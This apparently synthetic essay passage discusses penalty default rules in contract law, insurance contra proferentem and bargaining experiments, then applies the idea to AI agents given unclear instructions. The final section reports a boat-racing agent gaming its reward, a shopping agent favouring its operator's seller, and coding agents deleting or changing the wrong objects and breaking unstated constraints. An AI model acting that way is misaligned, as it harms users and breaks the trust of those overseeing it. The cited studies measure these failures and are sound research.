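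This answer does not work for the Hadley rule. The miller knows about his idle mill, but the carrier, which handles thousands of shipments, is more likely to know the law. If the law penalises the miller, he may not know that he should tell the carrier about the mill. If it penalises the carrier by making it liable for every loss, the carrier can print a blanket limit on its liability. The miller then learns about the law, but the carrier learns nothing about the mill. Ayres and Gertner's answer therefore works best where the missing information is the law itself.

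Even there, it depends on the repeat player knowing the law. In a telephone survey of employers in five states, published in 1995, J. Hoult Verkerke found that a significant proportion were "woefully ignorant" of the legal consequences of their employment practices. He had not set out to test their knowledge, and the remark comes from his interview notes. Kim thought employers probably still made fewer and less serious mistakes than workers, because they have lawyers and hire people often, but she knew of no systematic study. Gluck and Bressman's drafters are another example of people who do something every day without knowing all the rules that apply to it.

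A lawmaker also has to decide which side the default should penalise. Craswell asks whether to decide this in advance for a whole category of contracts or separately in each case. A default that penalised all employers would treat an airline and a café with one waiter as equally knowledgeable. Deciding case by case would be more accurate, but the café owner would then have to predict whether a court would consider her the knowledgeable party to know whether she needed a clause.

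### Whether the message gets through

The employer's statement also has to inform the worker, which Kim's survey partly tested. She asked respondents about a company whose personnel manual reserved the right to dismiss employees at any time, with or without cause, and which then dismissed a worker to hire someone cheaper. Of the 277 respondents who had not originally called such a dismissal lawful, 74% said it was unlawful even with this disclaimer.

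Employers who wanted to avoid a just-cause default would probably use a sentence like that one, and many already do. In Verkerke's survey, 52% of employers stated in their documents that they could dismiss workers at will, although the law already allowed it, while 33% had no term on dismissal and 15% promised to dismiss only for cause. Kim thought the 15% was too high because Verkerke counted statements that some states' courts would not enforce. If the default changed, about half of employers would barely need to change their documents. The new rule would prompt statements only from employers that now say nothing, and most of the workers who are wrong about the law might not believe those statements.

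The test is harsh because people can discount a sentence in a questionnaire more easily than an employer who raises the matter in an interview. Some respondents may also have understood the disclaimer but doubted that a court would uphold it. Kim suggested that courts could require employers to explain both the just-cause standard and what the worker would lose by giving it up. She recognised that the harder it is to contract around a default, the more it resembles a mandatory rule. The same problem arises with policyholders who do not read or understand their insurers' redrafted terms.

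A better-informed party may also say something misleading. Prescott, Bishara and Starr's *Understanding Noncompetition Agreements* (2016) found little sign that employers use fewer non-competes where courts won't enforce them. An employee in California, which prohibits the clauses, appears just as likely to have one as an employee in Florida, where courts are much more likely to enforce them. A clause with no legal force can still deter a worker who believes it is binding. Ayres and Gertner's answer is stronger where the rule is a default, because an employer's opt-out clause then changes the worker's rights, and a worker who believes the clause is correctly informed.

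In an experiment described in an earlier version of their article, Prescott and Starr (2022) told employees whether their own non-competes were enforceable. This influenced what the employees believed and how they expected to behave, but they still appeared to consider unenforceable clauses when deciding whether to take a new job.

Kim also had an argument for a just-cause default that does not depend on disclosure. She drew on the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who argued that when only one party is likely to know the law, the default should match what the other party's community commonly assumes. Under a just-cause default, workers whose employers said nothing would have the protection they already thought they had, even if employers were as confused about the law as workers. But this argument justifies a default that people can safely leave in place, so it would not support a penalty default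 that nobody expects.

### Knowledge that a survey of individuals can miss

A party who scores low on a survey about default rules may still be protected. A miller who has never heard of Hadley may use his trade association's order form, which states his likely losses, or have a lawyer who reviews his contracts. He may also be insured against stoppages by a company that asks whether he has a spare shaft before it sets his premium.

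Protection of this kind need not lead to the disclosure that a penalty default is meant to prompt. The trade association's form puts the same sentence in every order, so it is a blanket opt-out. The insurer learns about the missing spare, but the carrier does not. The lawyer knows the rule but won't know that the mill is idle unless the miller consults him about that shipment, and few shipments are worth a lawyer's fee.

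Ignorant customers may also benefit from the knowledge of others. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that if enough buyers compare offers, sellers compete for them by offering everyone better prices and terms. On their assumptions, a third of clothes dryer buyers might be enough. Kim doubted that the argument carries over to job security, partly because fewer than 10% of her respondents counted as informed even on a generous definition. The argument also helps less with penalty defaults meant to reveal a party's circumstances. Well-informed shippers can push a carrier to offer everyone a fair price for extra cover, but they can't tell it which of its other customers has an idle mill.

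Average knowledge may be the wrong thing to measure. For the Hadley rule to work, only the high-loss shippers need to know about it, and they have the most reason to find out. Four shippers in five could be ignorant of the rule without any effect on which shippers disclose their potential losses. Kim's figures are weak evidence on whether people with more at stake learn more. Respondents who had earned at least $50,000 a year averaged 44% on the six questions, and those who had earned less than $15,000 averaged 37%, but the higher group had only 14 people.

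Kim's questions also described each dismissal before asking about it, so the answers show what respondents thought the law was, but not whether they had considered dismissal when they took their last job or how likely they had thought it. When she asked what they had learned before accepting that job, 43% said they had received a written description of the employer's dismissal policy, and 32% said they had heard from someone else whether the employer treated its workers fairly. Almost a quarter had learned nothing about the risk of dismissal from any source on her list.

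## How drafters and bargainers respond to a harsh default

Insurers know the law that applies to their contracts. The legal scholar James Fischer wrote in 1992 that no other industry does as much to collect court decisions and use them to draft standard terms. American property and casualty insurers often draft together through an organisation called the Insurance Services Office, and a single form may go to millions of customers. If a harsh default can make a party who knows the law inform one who doesn't, it should do so in insurance.

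Courts use the default rule contra proferentem in insurance cases more than any other principle of interpretation. Boardman argues that it is a real penalty default but mostly fails as one.

### Water below the surface of the ground

Insurance policies rarely leave out a term. They grant coverage, then list exclusions, some with exceptions that restore part of the coverage, so almost any loss falls under some clause. But Boardman also counts a term with no clear meaning, or with two, as a gap, reasoning that two conflicting instructions leave a court no better off than no instruction. For example, when hijackers seized a Pan American airliner in 1970, some of the policies involved excluded losses from "insurrection", "rebellion" or "civil commotion", and there were sound arguments on both sides about whether a political hijacking was any of these.

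When a court applies contra proferentem to a gap of this kind, it fills the gap with some version of a term requiring the insurer to cover the loss. The insurer can avoid that result in future by writing a clearer exclusion.

*Adrian Associates v. National Surety Corp.* (1982) shows the doctrine at its strictest. The damage came from an underground water main, and the policy excluded damage by "water below the surface of the ground". The insurer argued that the exclusion applied whatever the water's source. The Texas Court of Appeals found the phrase ambiguous because it did not specify whether the water had to come from a natural source. Of the two exclusions just before it, one concerned natural water, such as floods and tides, and the other water backing up through sewers and drains. The court wrote that if the insurer had meant all underground water, it "would have said so". The court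 also held that it had to adopt the policyholder's reading of an exclusion unless that reading was unreasonable, even if the insurer's reading was closer to what the parties intended.

The decision can easily be described as a penalty default. The insurer knew it wanted to exclude water from any source, the customer may not have known this, and the insurer could have added "from whatever source". Losing gives the insurer a reason to add those words to its next policy.

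Boardman doubts that there was a gap. The clause didn't specify the water's colour or temperature either, and nobody would infer that it left out hot or green water. Similarly, a contract for "delivery on Tuesday" doesn't leave Wednesday open by failing to mention it. She contrasts this with a policy that limits benefits for "mental illness" without defining it. Customers and judges have to guess whether the phrase includes autism or alcoholism, and a few more words would help them. An insurer gains less from writing clearly if courts also find gaps in its clear sentences.

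### Whether the label fits

One objection to Boardman's classification is that contra proferentem is mandatory. Courts would ignore a clause telling them to resolve ambiguities in the insurer's favour. The legal scholar Michael Rappaport concluded, in a passing remark, that the doctrine is a mandatory part of every insurance contract to which it applies. Boardman agrees but says that the terms the doctrine produces are defaults. The Texas insurer couldn't stop courts from applying the doctrine, but it could have excluded underground water in plainer words.

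Her answer depends on courts accepting the plainer words, which they don't always do. Insurers rewrote an exclusion in commercial policies so that they would cover only "sudden and accidental" pollution. More than one court then held that "sudden" did not refer to time. Boardman thinks these courts were refusing to let insurers have the exclusion they wanted. Where that is true, the coverage is mandatory in practice.

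Posner objected that the doctrine is majoritarian. Customers are wary of buying a policy they don't understand, so insurers might willingly agree that courts should read unclear terms against them. The Supreme Court of Indiana reasoned similarly in 1985, writing that courts should read an ambiguous policy to further its basic purpose of indemnity. Boardman replies that if insurers wanted the doctrine, they could put it in their policies and courts would enforce it. This reply is weak because insurers don't need to write a clause that the law already supplies, so they would leave it out whether or not Posner was right.

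Boardman's better reply is that courts applying the doctrine take the insurer's position in the lawsuit, after the loss, and impose the opposite, without asking what the two sides would have agreed to. A customer whose cellar has flooded wants coverage for burst mains, but might have refused to pay for it when buying the policy. Boardman accepts that the result will sometimes match what the parties would have chosen, and thinks we should be agnostic about how often.

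Posner also classed contra proferentem as a rule of interpretation, which on his scheme a court applies before it looks for gaps. But Boardman cites Arthur Corbin, who wrote in his treatise on American contract law that the doctrine doesn't help a court determine what the parties meant and is chiefly a rule of policy "favoring the underdog". The Supreme Court of Michigan agreed in 2003, describing it as a way to resolve a dispute when the court cannot determine the parties' intent. In Boardman's account, the court interprets the contract when it decides that a term is ambiguous, and it fills the gap when it then rules for the policyholder. The Texas version of the doctrine supports her, because it requires a court to prefer the policyholder's reading even when the insurer's is closer to the parties' intent. Posner could still say that the court usually adopts one of the possible meanings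 of the contract's words.

Boardman has the stronger argument under the purpose test, which asks whether a rule's makers wanted to draw out information. She suggests that contra proferentem may be the only default that passes simply by being stated, because it deliberately gives drafters a meaning they don't want, with the expectation that they will write more clearly next time. We can't tell whether contra proferentem passes the majority-preference test. It does worst on the effect test, because insurers often respond in ways that leave their customers no better informed.

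### What insurers do after losing

An insurer that has lost a case like *Adrian Associates* can clarify the exclusion, add the coverage to the policy, or leave the wording as it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year one house in a thousand suffers $10,000 of damage from a burst main. Covering this costs the insurer an average of $10 a year per policy, which a clear exclusion would save.

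Boardman gives several reasons why insurers might not clarify the exclusion right away. Brokers have to learn the new wording, and in some states a regulator has to approve it. A court may find the new wording ambiguous too, or reject the exclusion however it is worded. Judges have settled on a meaning for the old wording, so the insurer can work out what it costs and include that in the premium. Boardman thinks many insurers care more about having a settled meaning than about which meaning it is.

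The penalty is also weak because it falls on the whole industry. Competitors could undercut an insurer that bore the $10 alone, but when all insurers use the same clause, they all bear the cost and can pass it on to customers. Boardman concludes that insurers can be indifferent to a penalty that their competitors face equally and buyers ultimately pay.

However, an insurer whose new exclusion held up in court could charge $10 less than its competitors. If the new wording has only an even chance of holding up, the expected saving is $5. Once a court has approved it, other insurers can adopt similar wording and cut their prices too. The insurer that redrafts first pays for the litigation and soon loses its advantage, so each has a reason to wait. Drafting through a common organisation spreads the cost, but then no member can expect an advantage over the others.

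Leaving the wording alone may cost an insurer very little. A customer with a flooded cellar reads that the policy excludes water below the surface of the ground, and gives up. If only one in twenty sues and wins, the coverage costs 50 cents per policy instead of $10. Customers are then less well informed than before the ruling, because the insurer knows that judges will read the clause in the customer's favour, while the customer still believes what it appears to mean. Boardman calls leaving the wording alone the most puzzling response, and gives evidence that it happens. In 2001 a federal appeals court complained that insurers were still using a phrase that had been litigated across the country for thirty years. Insurers also kept using the term "property damage", although courts disagreed about whether it included the loss of electronic data.

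An insurer that accepts the court's reading rewrites the clause to include burst mains and charges customers about $10 more. The wording may now be clear, but customers have to pay for coverage they may not want. They are better off only if most of them would have paid $10 for it, and Boardman argues that insurers would normally already have been selling coverage that customers valued that much. The change therefore helps customers only if the market had been failing to supply something they wanted and a court happened to find the relevant clause ambiguous. She allows that insurers may learn from a series of lawsuits that they have misjudged what customers want. But a policyholder's claim in court is poor evidence of what customers want, because everyone wants coverage after a loss.

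Clearer wording may not inform customers either. In Boardman's view, insurers write for judges, while judges ask whether an ordinary customer would understand the clause. A policy may contain hundreds of exclusions, and customers wouldn't read a sheet that listed them all in bold type. Boardman is more hopeful about customers who read a policy after a loss, when it can help them decide whether to make a claim, sue or change insurers, but by then they have already bought the policy.

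Courts could make it easier for insurers to redraft. Judges often remark that the insurer could easily have written a clearer clause, and Boardman suggests that they should recommend one. She also proposes a version of the doctrine that asks whether a judge, rather than a customer, finds the clause unclear. Another version, which like Kim's argument draws on Randy Barnett, would give an ambiguous term the meaning customers commonly assume it has. In her example, one spouse burns down a jointly insured house. If most homeowners assume that the innocent spouse can recover, that would be the default. But customers have no common assumption on many questions, and the court would need another rule for those.

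### What Boardman's evidence supports

Boardman states that nobody has measured how often insurers respond in each way. Her evidence is mostly court cases and the policy clauses they concerned. They show that insurers have sometimes kept wording after courts read it against them, and that insurers can redraft and still lose. She infers the reasons for this, such as the wish for a settled meaning, from the insurers' incentives. She also infers that the harm to customers may outweigh the benefit of the clauses that insurers do improve, but acknowledges that she can't prove it.

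Court cases are also a poor sample, since they leave out clauses that insurers wrote clearly from the start because they feared the doctrine. Boardman accepts that the doctrine may improve first drafts, but she cannot say by how much. She also doubts that the extra care is worth it, since the industry already spends heavily on drafting.

Old policy forms would provide better evidence. Researchers could take clauses that courts had read against insurers and similar clauses that courts had upheld, and count how many of each the industry changed over the next ten years. If it changed both at about the same rate, the penalty probably had little effect. Researchers would also need to check whether customers understood the new wording better than the old.

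### Contracts between firms

Contra proferentem matters less when both sides are sophisticated. According to Boardman, some courts decline to apply it in such cases, especially when neither side can accurately be called the drafter. The terms of firms' own contracts are therefore the best evidence of how they respond to defaults they dislike.

Schwartz and Scott report that commercial parties have kept the common law's small set of default rules but contract out of the default standards that the Uniform Commercial Code and the second Restatement added. A judge needs to know something about the trade to apply a standard such as reasonableness, but not to apply the market measure of damages. Firms sometimes put standards in their own contracts, but Schwartz and Scott report that they add specific terms showing what the parties were trying to achieve. For example, a contract might require a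 distributor to use its "best efforts" and also set a sales target for each region.

If Schwartz and Scott are right, firms do replace defaults they dislike. But this doesn't test penalty defaults, because the drafters of the standards hoped that parties would accept them. Nor does it show that the firms revealed anything, since a firm can exclude a standard with the same clause in every contract. Evidence of disclosure would be terms that vary with the parties' circumstances, such as a miller's estimate of what a stoppage would cost him.

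The dispute over "sudden and accidental" pollution comes closer, because courts read the phrase against insurers that had drafted it for business customers. It shows how drafters respond to a harsh reading of their words, but not whether a harsh default gets a silent party to speak, since the insurers had already stated the limit they wanted.

The defaults that firms leave in place are also hard to interpret. Schwartz and Scott treat a gap as a sign that the parties accept the rule that fills it, but the parties may have wanted different replacements and failed to agree on one. A contract doesn't record what each party would have preferred, but researchers can find out in an experiment.

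### An experiment on breach remedies

Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans (2006), in *On the Importance of Default Breach Remedies*, had 160 students at the University of Amsterdam bargain for money as buyers and sellers. The good was worth 420 points to the buyer and cost the seller 130 to produce. After they agreed on a contract, a computer drew an outside price between 0 and 699 that the seller could get by breaking the contract and selling to someone else. Breach is efficient only if the outside price is above 420, because the outsider then values the good more than the buyer does.

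The students could choose from only four contracts. The table shows what each side would earn on average if the seller always did what paid him best.

| Contract | Price | Seller pays if he breaks the contract | Seller's expected points | Buyer's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 340 | 80 | 266 | 80 |
| No compensation | 140 | 0 | 234 | 56 |
| Prohibitive compensation | 364 | 336 | 234 | 56 |
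| Breach impossible | 364 | – | 234 | 56 |

Under full compensation, a seller who breaks the contract pays the buyer the 80 points she would have gained from the deal, so he sells elsewhere only when the outside price is above 420. Under the contract with no compensation, he sells elsewhere whenever the outside price is above 140, which is too often. Under the other two contracts, he never gains by selling elsewhere. Risk-neutral buyers and sellers should both want full compensation, and the price in the table already divides the gain between them.

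Each session used one of the four contracts as its default throughout, and its 20 students played 20 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the buyer or the seller proposed a contract, and the default applied if the other side rejected it.

The default had little effect on what the students proposed. The only clear sign that proposers favored it was that sellers proposed the contract that made breach impossible more often when it was the default. In twelve comparisons between pairs of contracts, those who responded to proposals never chose a contract significantly more often when it was the default, and in four they chose it significantly less often.

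Even so, the default strongly affected which contract the students ended up with. Full compensation governed 84% of the rounds in which it was the default, but only 40% of the 1,200 rounds in which another contract was the default. The default applied in 523 of those 1,200 rounds, and in 307 of the 523, one student had proposed replacing it and the other had refused. An inefficient default therefore often stayed in place because the two sides disagreed about what should replace it.

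They disagreed more than the theory predicts. Only 44% of sellers' proposals and 57% of buyers' proposals were for full compensation. In a separate task that gave students a financial reason to rank the contracts honestly, 68% of buyers and 48% of sellers put full compensation first. Students' attitudes to risk, which Sloof and colleagues also measured, did not explain the difference. They suspect that sellers wanted to avoid regret, though they did not measure it. Full compensation gives a seller the highest average earnings, but once he knows the outside price he can always see that another contract would have paid him more.

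These results weaken the inference that firms accept a default because they leave it in place. They also point to a risk in using penalty defaults. Lawmakers who choose a bad term on purpose are relying on the parties to replace it. In this experiment changing the term cost nothing, yet students often failed to change it. (When the default was full compensation, responders refused two-thirds of the proposals to move away from it, so they were not simply refusing everything.)

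### Tor's comment and the design

The effect of the default depends partly on how the experiment treated disagreement. In contract law, a default rule applies only if the parties make a contract. If a miller and a carrier can't agree on terms, the carrier doesn't ship the miller's goods and no default rule applies. In the experiment, two students who disagreed still had a deal, with a price already set.

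Tor (2007), commenting in the journal that published the study, argued that the "default contract" was more like a legal right than a contractual default, because it applied whether or not the students reached an agreement. He thought that people might not treat an ordinary contractual default as their starting point, since it depends on reaching an agreement. That couldn't explain why the students didn't cling to this default, so Tor concluded that the reason must lie elsewhere in the experiment's design. More generally, he warned in *On Contractual Defaults and Experimental Law and Economics* that people's behaviour depends on context, so an experiment that leaves out the legal setting may reveal little about law.

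Sloof and colleagues acknowledged that the default might have mattered less if disagreement had left the students with no contract, or if they had been able to bargain back and forth. With no contract to fall back on, a student who rejected an offer would risk losing the whole deal, so more students might accept. Sloof and colleagues also mention some evidence that this change would make little difference. When Ernst Fehr and two colleagues changed what happened after a disagreement, players chose much the same pattern of ownership, though that experiment was about ownership rights rather than default contract terms.

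### Other experiments on defaults

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In 1988, Stewart Schwab had pairs of people bargain over contracts that came with a presumption in favour of one side. The presumption did not affect how efficient their bargains were, but the side it favoured got a better deal. Russell Korobkin asked people to imagine they were lawyers advising a client on a shipping contract much like the one in *Hadley v. Baxendale*. Each group favoured the liability clause he had presented to it as the law. Participants in both experiments had no money at stake, and Korobkin's did not bargain with anyone.

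Isabel Marcin and Andreas Nicklisch tried to improve on Korobkin's study in *Testing the Endowment Effect for Default Rules*. In their experiment, 107 students in Hamburg played a company or its deliverer for real money, with a 50% chance that the goods would arrive late. Under one default the deliverer paid for the whole loss, and under the other it paid nothing. Students generally demanded more to give up the safe position than they would pay to get it. The median ratio was 1.31 when they traded with each other and 1.45 when a computer drew the price at random, which removed any reason to bluff. The gap was smaller when the two contracts differed more in expected value.

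A gap of this size could matter in the shipping example. A high-loss shipper who stays silent under the Hadley rule bears an expected loss of 90, and speaking up costs him an extra 60. If he would demand 90 to give up full cover, the Hamburg ratios imply that he would pay only 69 or 62 to get it. He would still speak, but a slightly higher price would keep him silent.

The Hamburg and Amsterdam results may be compatible. Students in Hamburg could name any price within a range, so even a small bias would show up. Students in Amsterdam had to choose among four fixed contracts, so a small bias might not have changed their choice.

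### Whether anyone has tested disclosure

None of the experiments on breach remedies and liability clauses described here gives one side information that the other needs. In Amsterdam both sides learned the outside price, and neither knew more than the other beforehand. In Hamburg both sides knew what a delay would cost and how likely it was. These experiments can therefore show whether people replace a default, but not whether replacing it reveals information.

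Other experiments have given participants private information without varying a legal default. *Contracting under Asymmetric Information and Externalities* describes an experiment in which one player decides whether to go ahead with a project that affects the other. Only that player knows whether the project would be worthwhile without an agreement. The researchers varied the size of the effect and the bargaining process. *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* found that people follow a default option more when they have less private information. One participant chose the default for another, so it could serve as advice, whereas a legal default fills a gap that both parties have left. No experiment seems to combine private information with a legal default.

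Researchers could base an experiment on the shipping example. They would tell each shipper, but not the carriers, whether a delay would cost him 100 or 1,000. Some groups would play under a damages limit of 100 and others under full compensation. If the carriers compete on price, the results would show whether shippers reveal their losses at the disclosure costs the model predicts. Giving some groups a single carrier would also test Johnston's claim that shippers keep quiet to avoid a higher price. To test Adler's objection, the researchers could make the low-loss shippers' losses uncertain. They could also leave some shippers unaware of the rule, to see how much of the effect depends on knowing it.

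## AI systems that ask, guess or stop when an instruction is unclear

If a user tells an AI system to delete the old backup of a database and the system finds three backups, the instruction has a gap, like the bakery's order that did not settle who would carry the flour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the theory of incomplete contracts applies to how people tell AI systems what to do.

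Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mostly discuss reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such gaps in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons as gaps in contracts. Designers can't foresee every circumstance, specifying more takes a lot of work, and nobody yet knows how to express some goals as a reward. Everyday instructions have gaps for similar reasons.

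People cope with gaps in contracts partly through implied terms. In one example, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its path. A worker paid only for moving boxes walks around the vase, because she knows that courts, employers and her own conscience would count the breakage against her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms that fill such gaps. They don't suggest building in a fixed list of norms, since nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held urgent medical equipment.

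The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has a similar device called implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant told to send a document by overnight mail, without being told which carrier to use. She may pick any reasonable one. If her spending limit is $100 and she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself. A software agent can't pay, so somebody else bears the loss.

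### Why users leave gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list strategic silence among the reasons for gaps in contracts, citing Ayres and Gertner. They add that this reason applies less obviously to AI, because designers don't bargain with machines over rewards. That weakens the case for a penalty default in AI systems. Unlike the miller, who fears a higher price, someone who wants a backup deleted gains nothing by hiding which one. He leaves it out because he is in a hurry or hasn't noticed that there are three backups.

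Strategic silence can return when the system also serves somebody else. Riedl and Desai describe a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. His AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A shopper who suspects this has the same reason to be vague as the miller, so Johnston's objection applies. If the agent refused to shop until he named the most he would pay, he would have to reveal a figure he should keep private.

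### Three defaults

When an instruction has a gap, a system can act on the most likely reading, ask the user, or leave the work undone until the user says what they want.

Acting on the likeliest reading is a majoritarian default, so a user with an unusual wish has to speak up.

Stopping when an instruction is unclear resembles a penalty default, because the user dislikes the result, is the informed party, and can avoid it by adding a few words. The closest legal rule stops courts from enforcing most sales of goods without a written quantity, so a court doesn't guess the missing amount.

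Asking has no real counterpart among contract defaults, because a court usually sees a contract only after something has gone wrong. The judges in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, for example, could not have asked the miller whether he had a spare shaft before he shipped the broken one. An AI system can ask because it receives the instruction while the user can still change it.

A system that asks also leaves the work undone while it waits for an answer, so the line between asking and stopping is blurred. But a question usually proposes a reading that the user can accept with one word, whereas after a stop he has to write the missing term himself.

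OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI expects a model carrying out tasks for someone to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This expectation amounts to a majoritarian default with a limit on the damage a wrong guess can do.

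Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. Anthropic wants Claude to find the best action even in situations that rules fail to anticipate. For unclear instructions, this is what Craswell calls tailoring, since whether the model asks or guesses depends on the case. As usual with tailoring, the user can't be sure beforehand whether a vague instruction will lead to a question or an action. Neither company's statement makes stopping the normal response to a gap in the instructions.

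### How good the guesses are

Language models can be very good at guessing missing terms. Arbel and Hoffman, in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts, removed a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models 88%.

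Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, though this was still better than any group of people did. One would expect this pattern from a majoritarian default, which serves parties with typical needs very well and others much worse. The experiment may overstate the models' ability, because every term they had to predict was one that the parties had managed to agree on.

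Guesses are much worse when an instruction fits several objects equally well. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 tasks from routine software operations, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. They based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. They wrote each instruction in 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the object, and how much harm a mistake could do, while the surroundings and the correct action stayed the same. The researchers tested five combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. The systems worked without asking permission for each step, and a program checked what they had changed.

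When the instruction named the object exactly, systems that acted did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" where several things were old, this fell to 8.6%, and systems that acted changed the wrong object in 75.1% of runs. The most cautious combination still acted on these vague references in 36.4% of runs, and the least cautious in 81.3%. Across all versions of the instructions, the systems changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

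The potential for harm made almost no difference to whether the systems acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained, and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. This is a serious fault, because whether to guess should depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. However, two of the three models were small versions, and stronger models may be more careful.

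### Gaps that a system doesn't notice

A system can ask or stop only if it detects the gap. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems do in *AM-Bench*, using 48 tasks, five models and four harnesses. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Context includes which data to use, and constraints are limits on what the system may do, such as a ban on opening a protected file. Three attempts at each combination made 20,160 runs. The table covers the complete version and the three with something missing.

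| Missing from the instruction | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, the systems mostly failed to finish the work, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, they completed as many tasks as usual, and every completed run broke a constraint that the user had in mind but hadn't stated. This is partly a result of the study's design, because Huang and colleagues gave the systems tools that led to forbidden material. It is still an example of the vase problem, in which the job gets finished and the user sees no sign that anything went wrong.

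The systems seldom asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues did not answer any questions during the runs, but estimated the effect of answers by substituting the same system's results on the complete instruction. By this estimate, answers would have raised the share of runs that did both things by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing.

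AI systems may have more trouble noticing a vague detail than a missing one. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from tasks in several ways and found that replacing a detail with a phrase like "the file" could cause particular trouble. Systems often confidently assumed the wrong file, whereas omitting the detail completely could lead them to notice that something was missing. Courts have less trouble with this because the parties' dispute brings the gap to their attention.

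### What a good answer is worth

When a system asks and someone answers carefully, the results improve a great deal. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks made from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The system received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then had to write the software without further help. A task counted as passed only if the software passed every test.

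Li and colleagues gave two of the nine models the same tasks under three conditions.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the incomplete request and the full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions. When the researchers tested the models' understanding, each model got between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements wrong even though the client had fully explained them.

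The client was another language model that had the complete requirements, and a separate model checked its replies before the system received them. The system also had instructions to clarify the important details. The results therefore show how much questions help when each one gets a careful answer, but they provide little evidence about whether systems ask at the right times.

Pu and colleagues studied systems that could choose whether to ask. They made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing tests and gave the systems a tool for questioning a simulated user. On one test, which involves using outside software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the complete tasks within three attempts. With one piece of information missing, it solved 60.5% when it could not ask questions and 73.7% when it could. With two pieces missing, the figures were 38.7% and 80.6%.

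They also point out that each question interrupts the user and delays the work, and that too many questions reduce the user's trust in the system. By their measure, GPT-5.2 asked too much and Google's Gemini models asked too little. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, likewise found that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method that keeps only the questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, and uses each answer to decide whether to ask another.

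How often a system asks depends heavily on its designers. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness and in 10.5% in another. In the other harness, it more often ended with a plan or a trial run and no question. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's harness includes a specific tool for asking the user. In AM-Bench too, one harness produced far more questions than the others, in 26.6% of runs on the incomplete tasks against 8.5% to 10.7%.

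Ji and colleagues also found that systems asked more questions as the object of an instruction became vaguer. The number of questions didn't rise steadily as the intended action became vaguer, and it hardly rose when a mistake would be serious. They explain that a missing object is easy to ask about because the system can list the candidates, while danger alone doesn't suggest a question.

### The cost of each default

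Suppose, with invented figures, that the most likely reading of an unclear instruction is right 80% of the time and that a wrong guess leaves the user 100 units worse off. Answering a question leaves him 2 units worse off. If the system leaves the work undone, he is 10 units worse off because of the delay and the effort of writing a fuller instruction.

Guessing then costs 20 on average. If the user reads the question and answers it properly, asking costs 2, which is far better than guessing or stopping. But some users will approve whatever the system proposes without reading it. Let u be the share of answers that users give in this way. Such an answer costs the user 2 and leaves him with the same one-in-five chance of a mistake, so asking costs an average of

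2 + 20u

Stopping is better than asking once this exceeds 10, which happens when u is above 0.4. Asking is still better than guessing until u reaches 0.9. Stopping is better here only because the user can't continue without writing something, and the example assumes that what he writes makes the instruction clear.

The result depends on what a mistake would cost. The table keeps the other figures and compares three kinds of task.

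| Cost of a wrong guess | Guess | Ask, 20% unread | Ask, 50% unread | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 42 | 102 | 10 |

Guessing is best for the least harmful mistakes, such as a badly worded draft that the user can throw away. For a mistake with a loss of 1,000, such as deleting the only good backup, stopping is better than asking if more than 4% of answers go unread. Tasks would move up the table if the system could undo its own actions, which is one way to understand why OpenAI combines filling in details with controlling side effects.

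### How many answers are unread

Published data on u are scarce. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic said that approving so many requests tires users, and gave this as a reason for a mode that needs fewer approvals.

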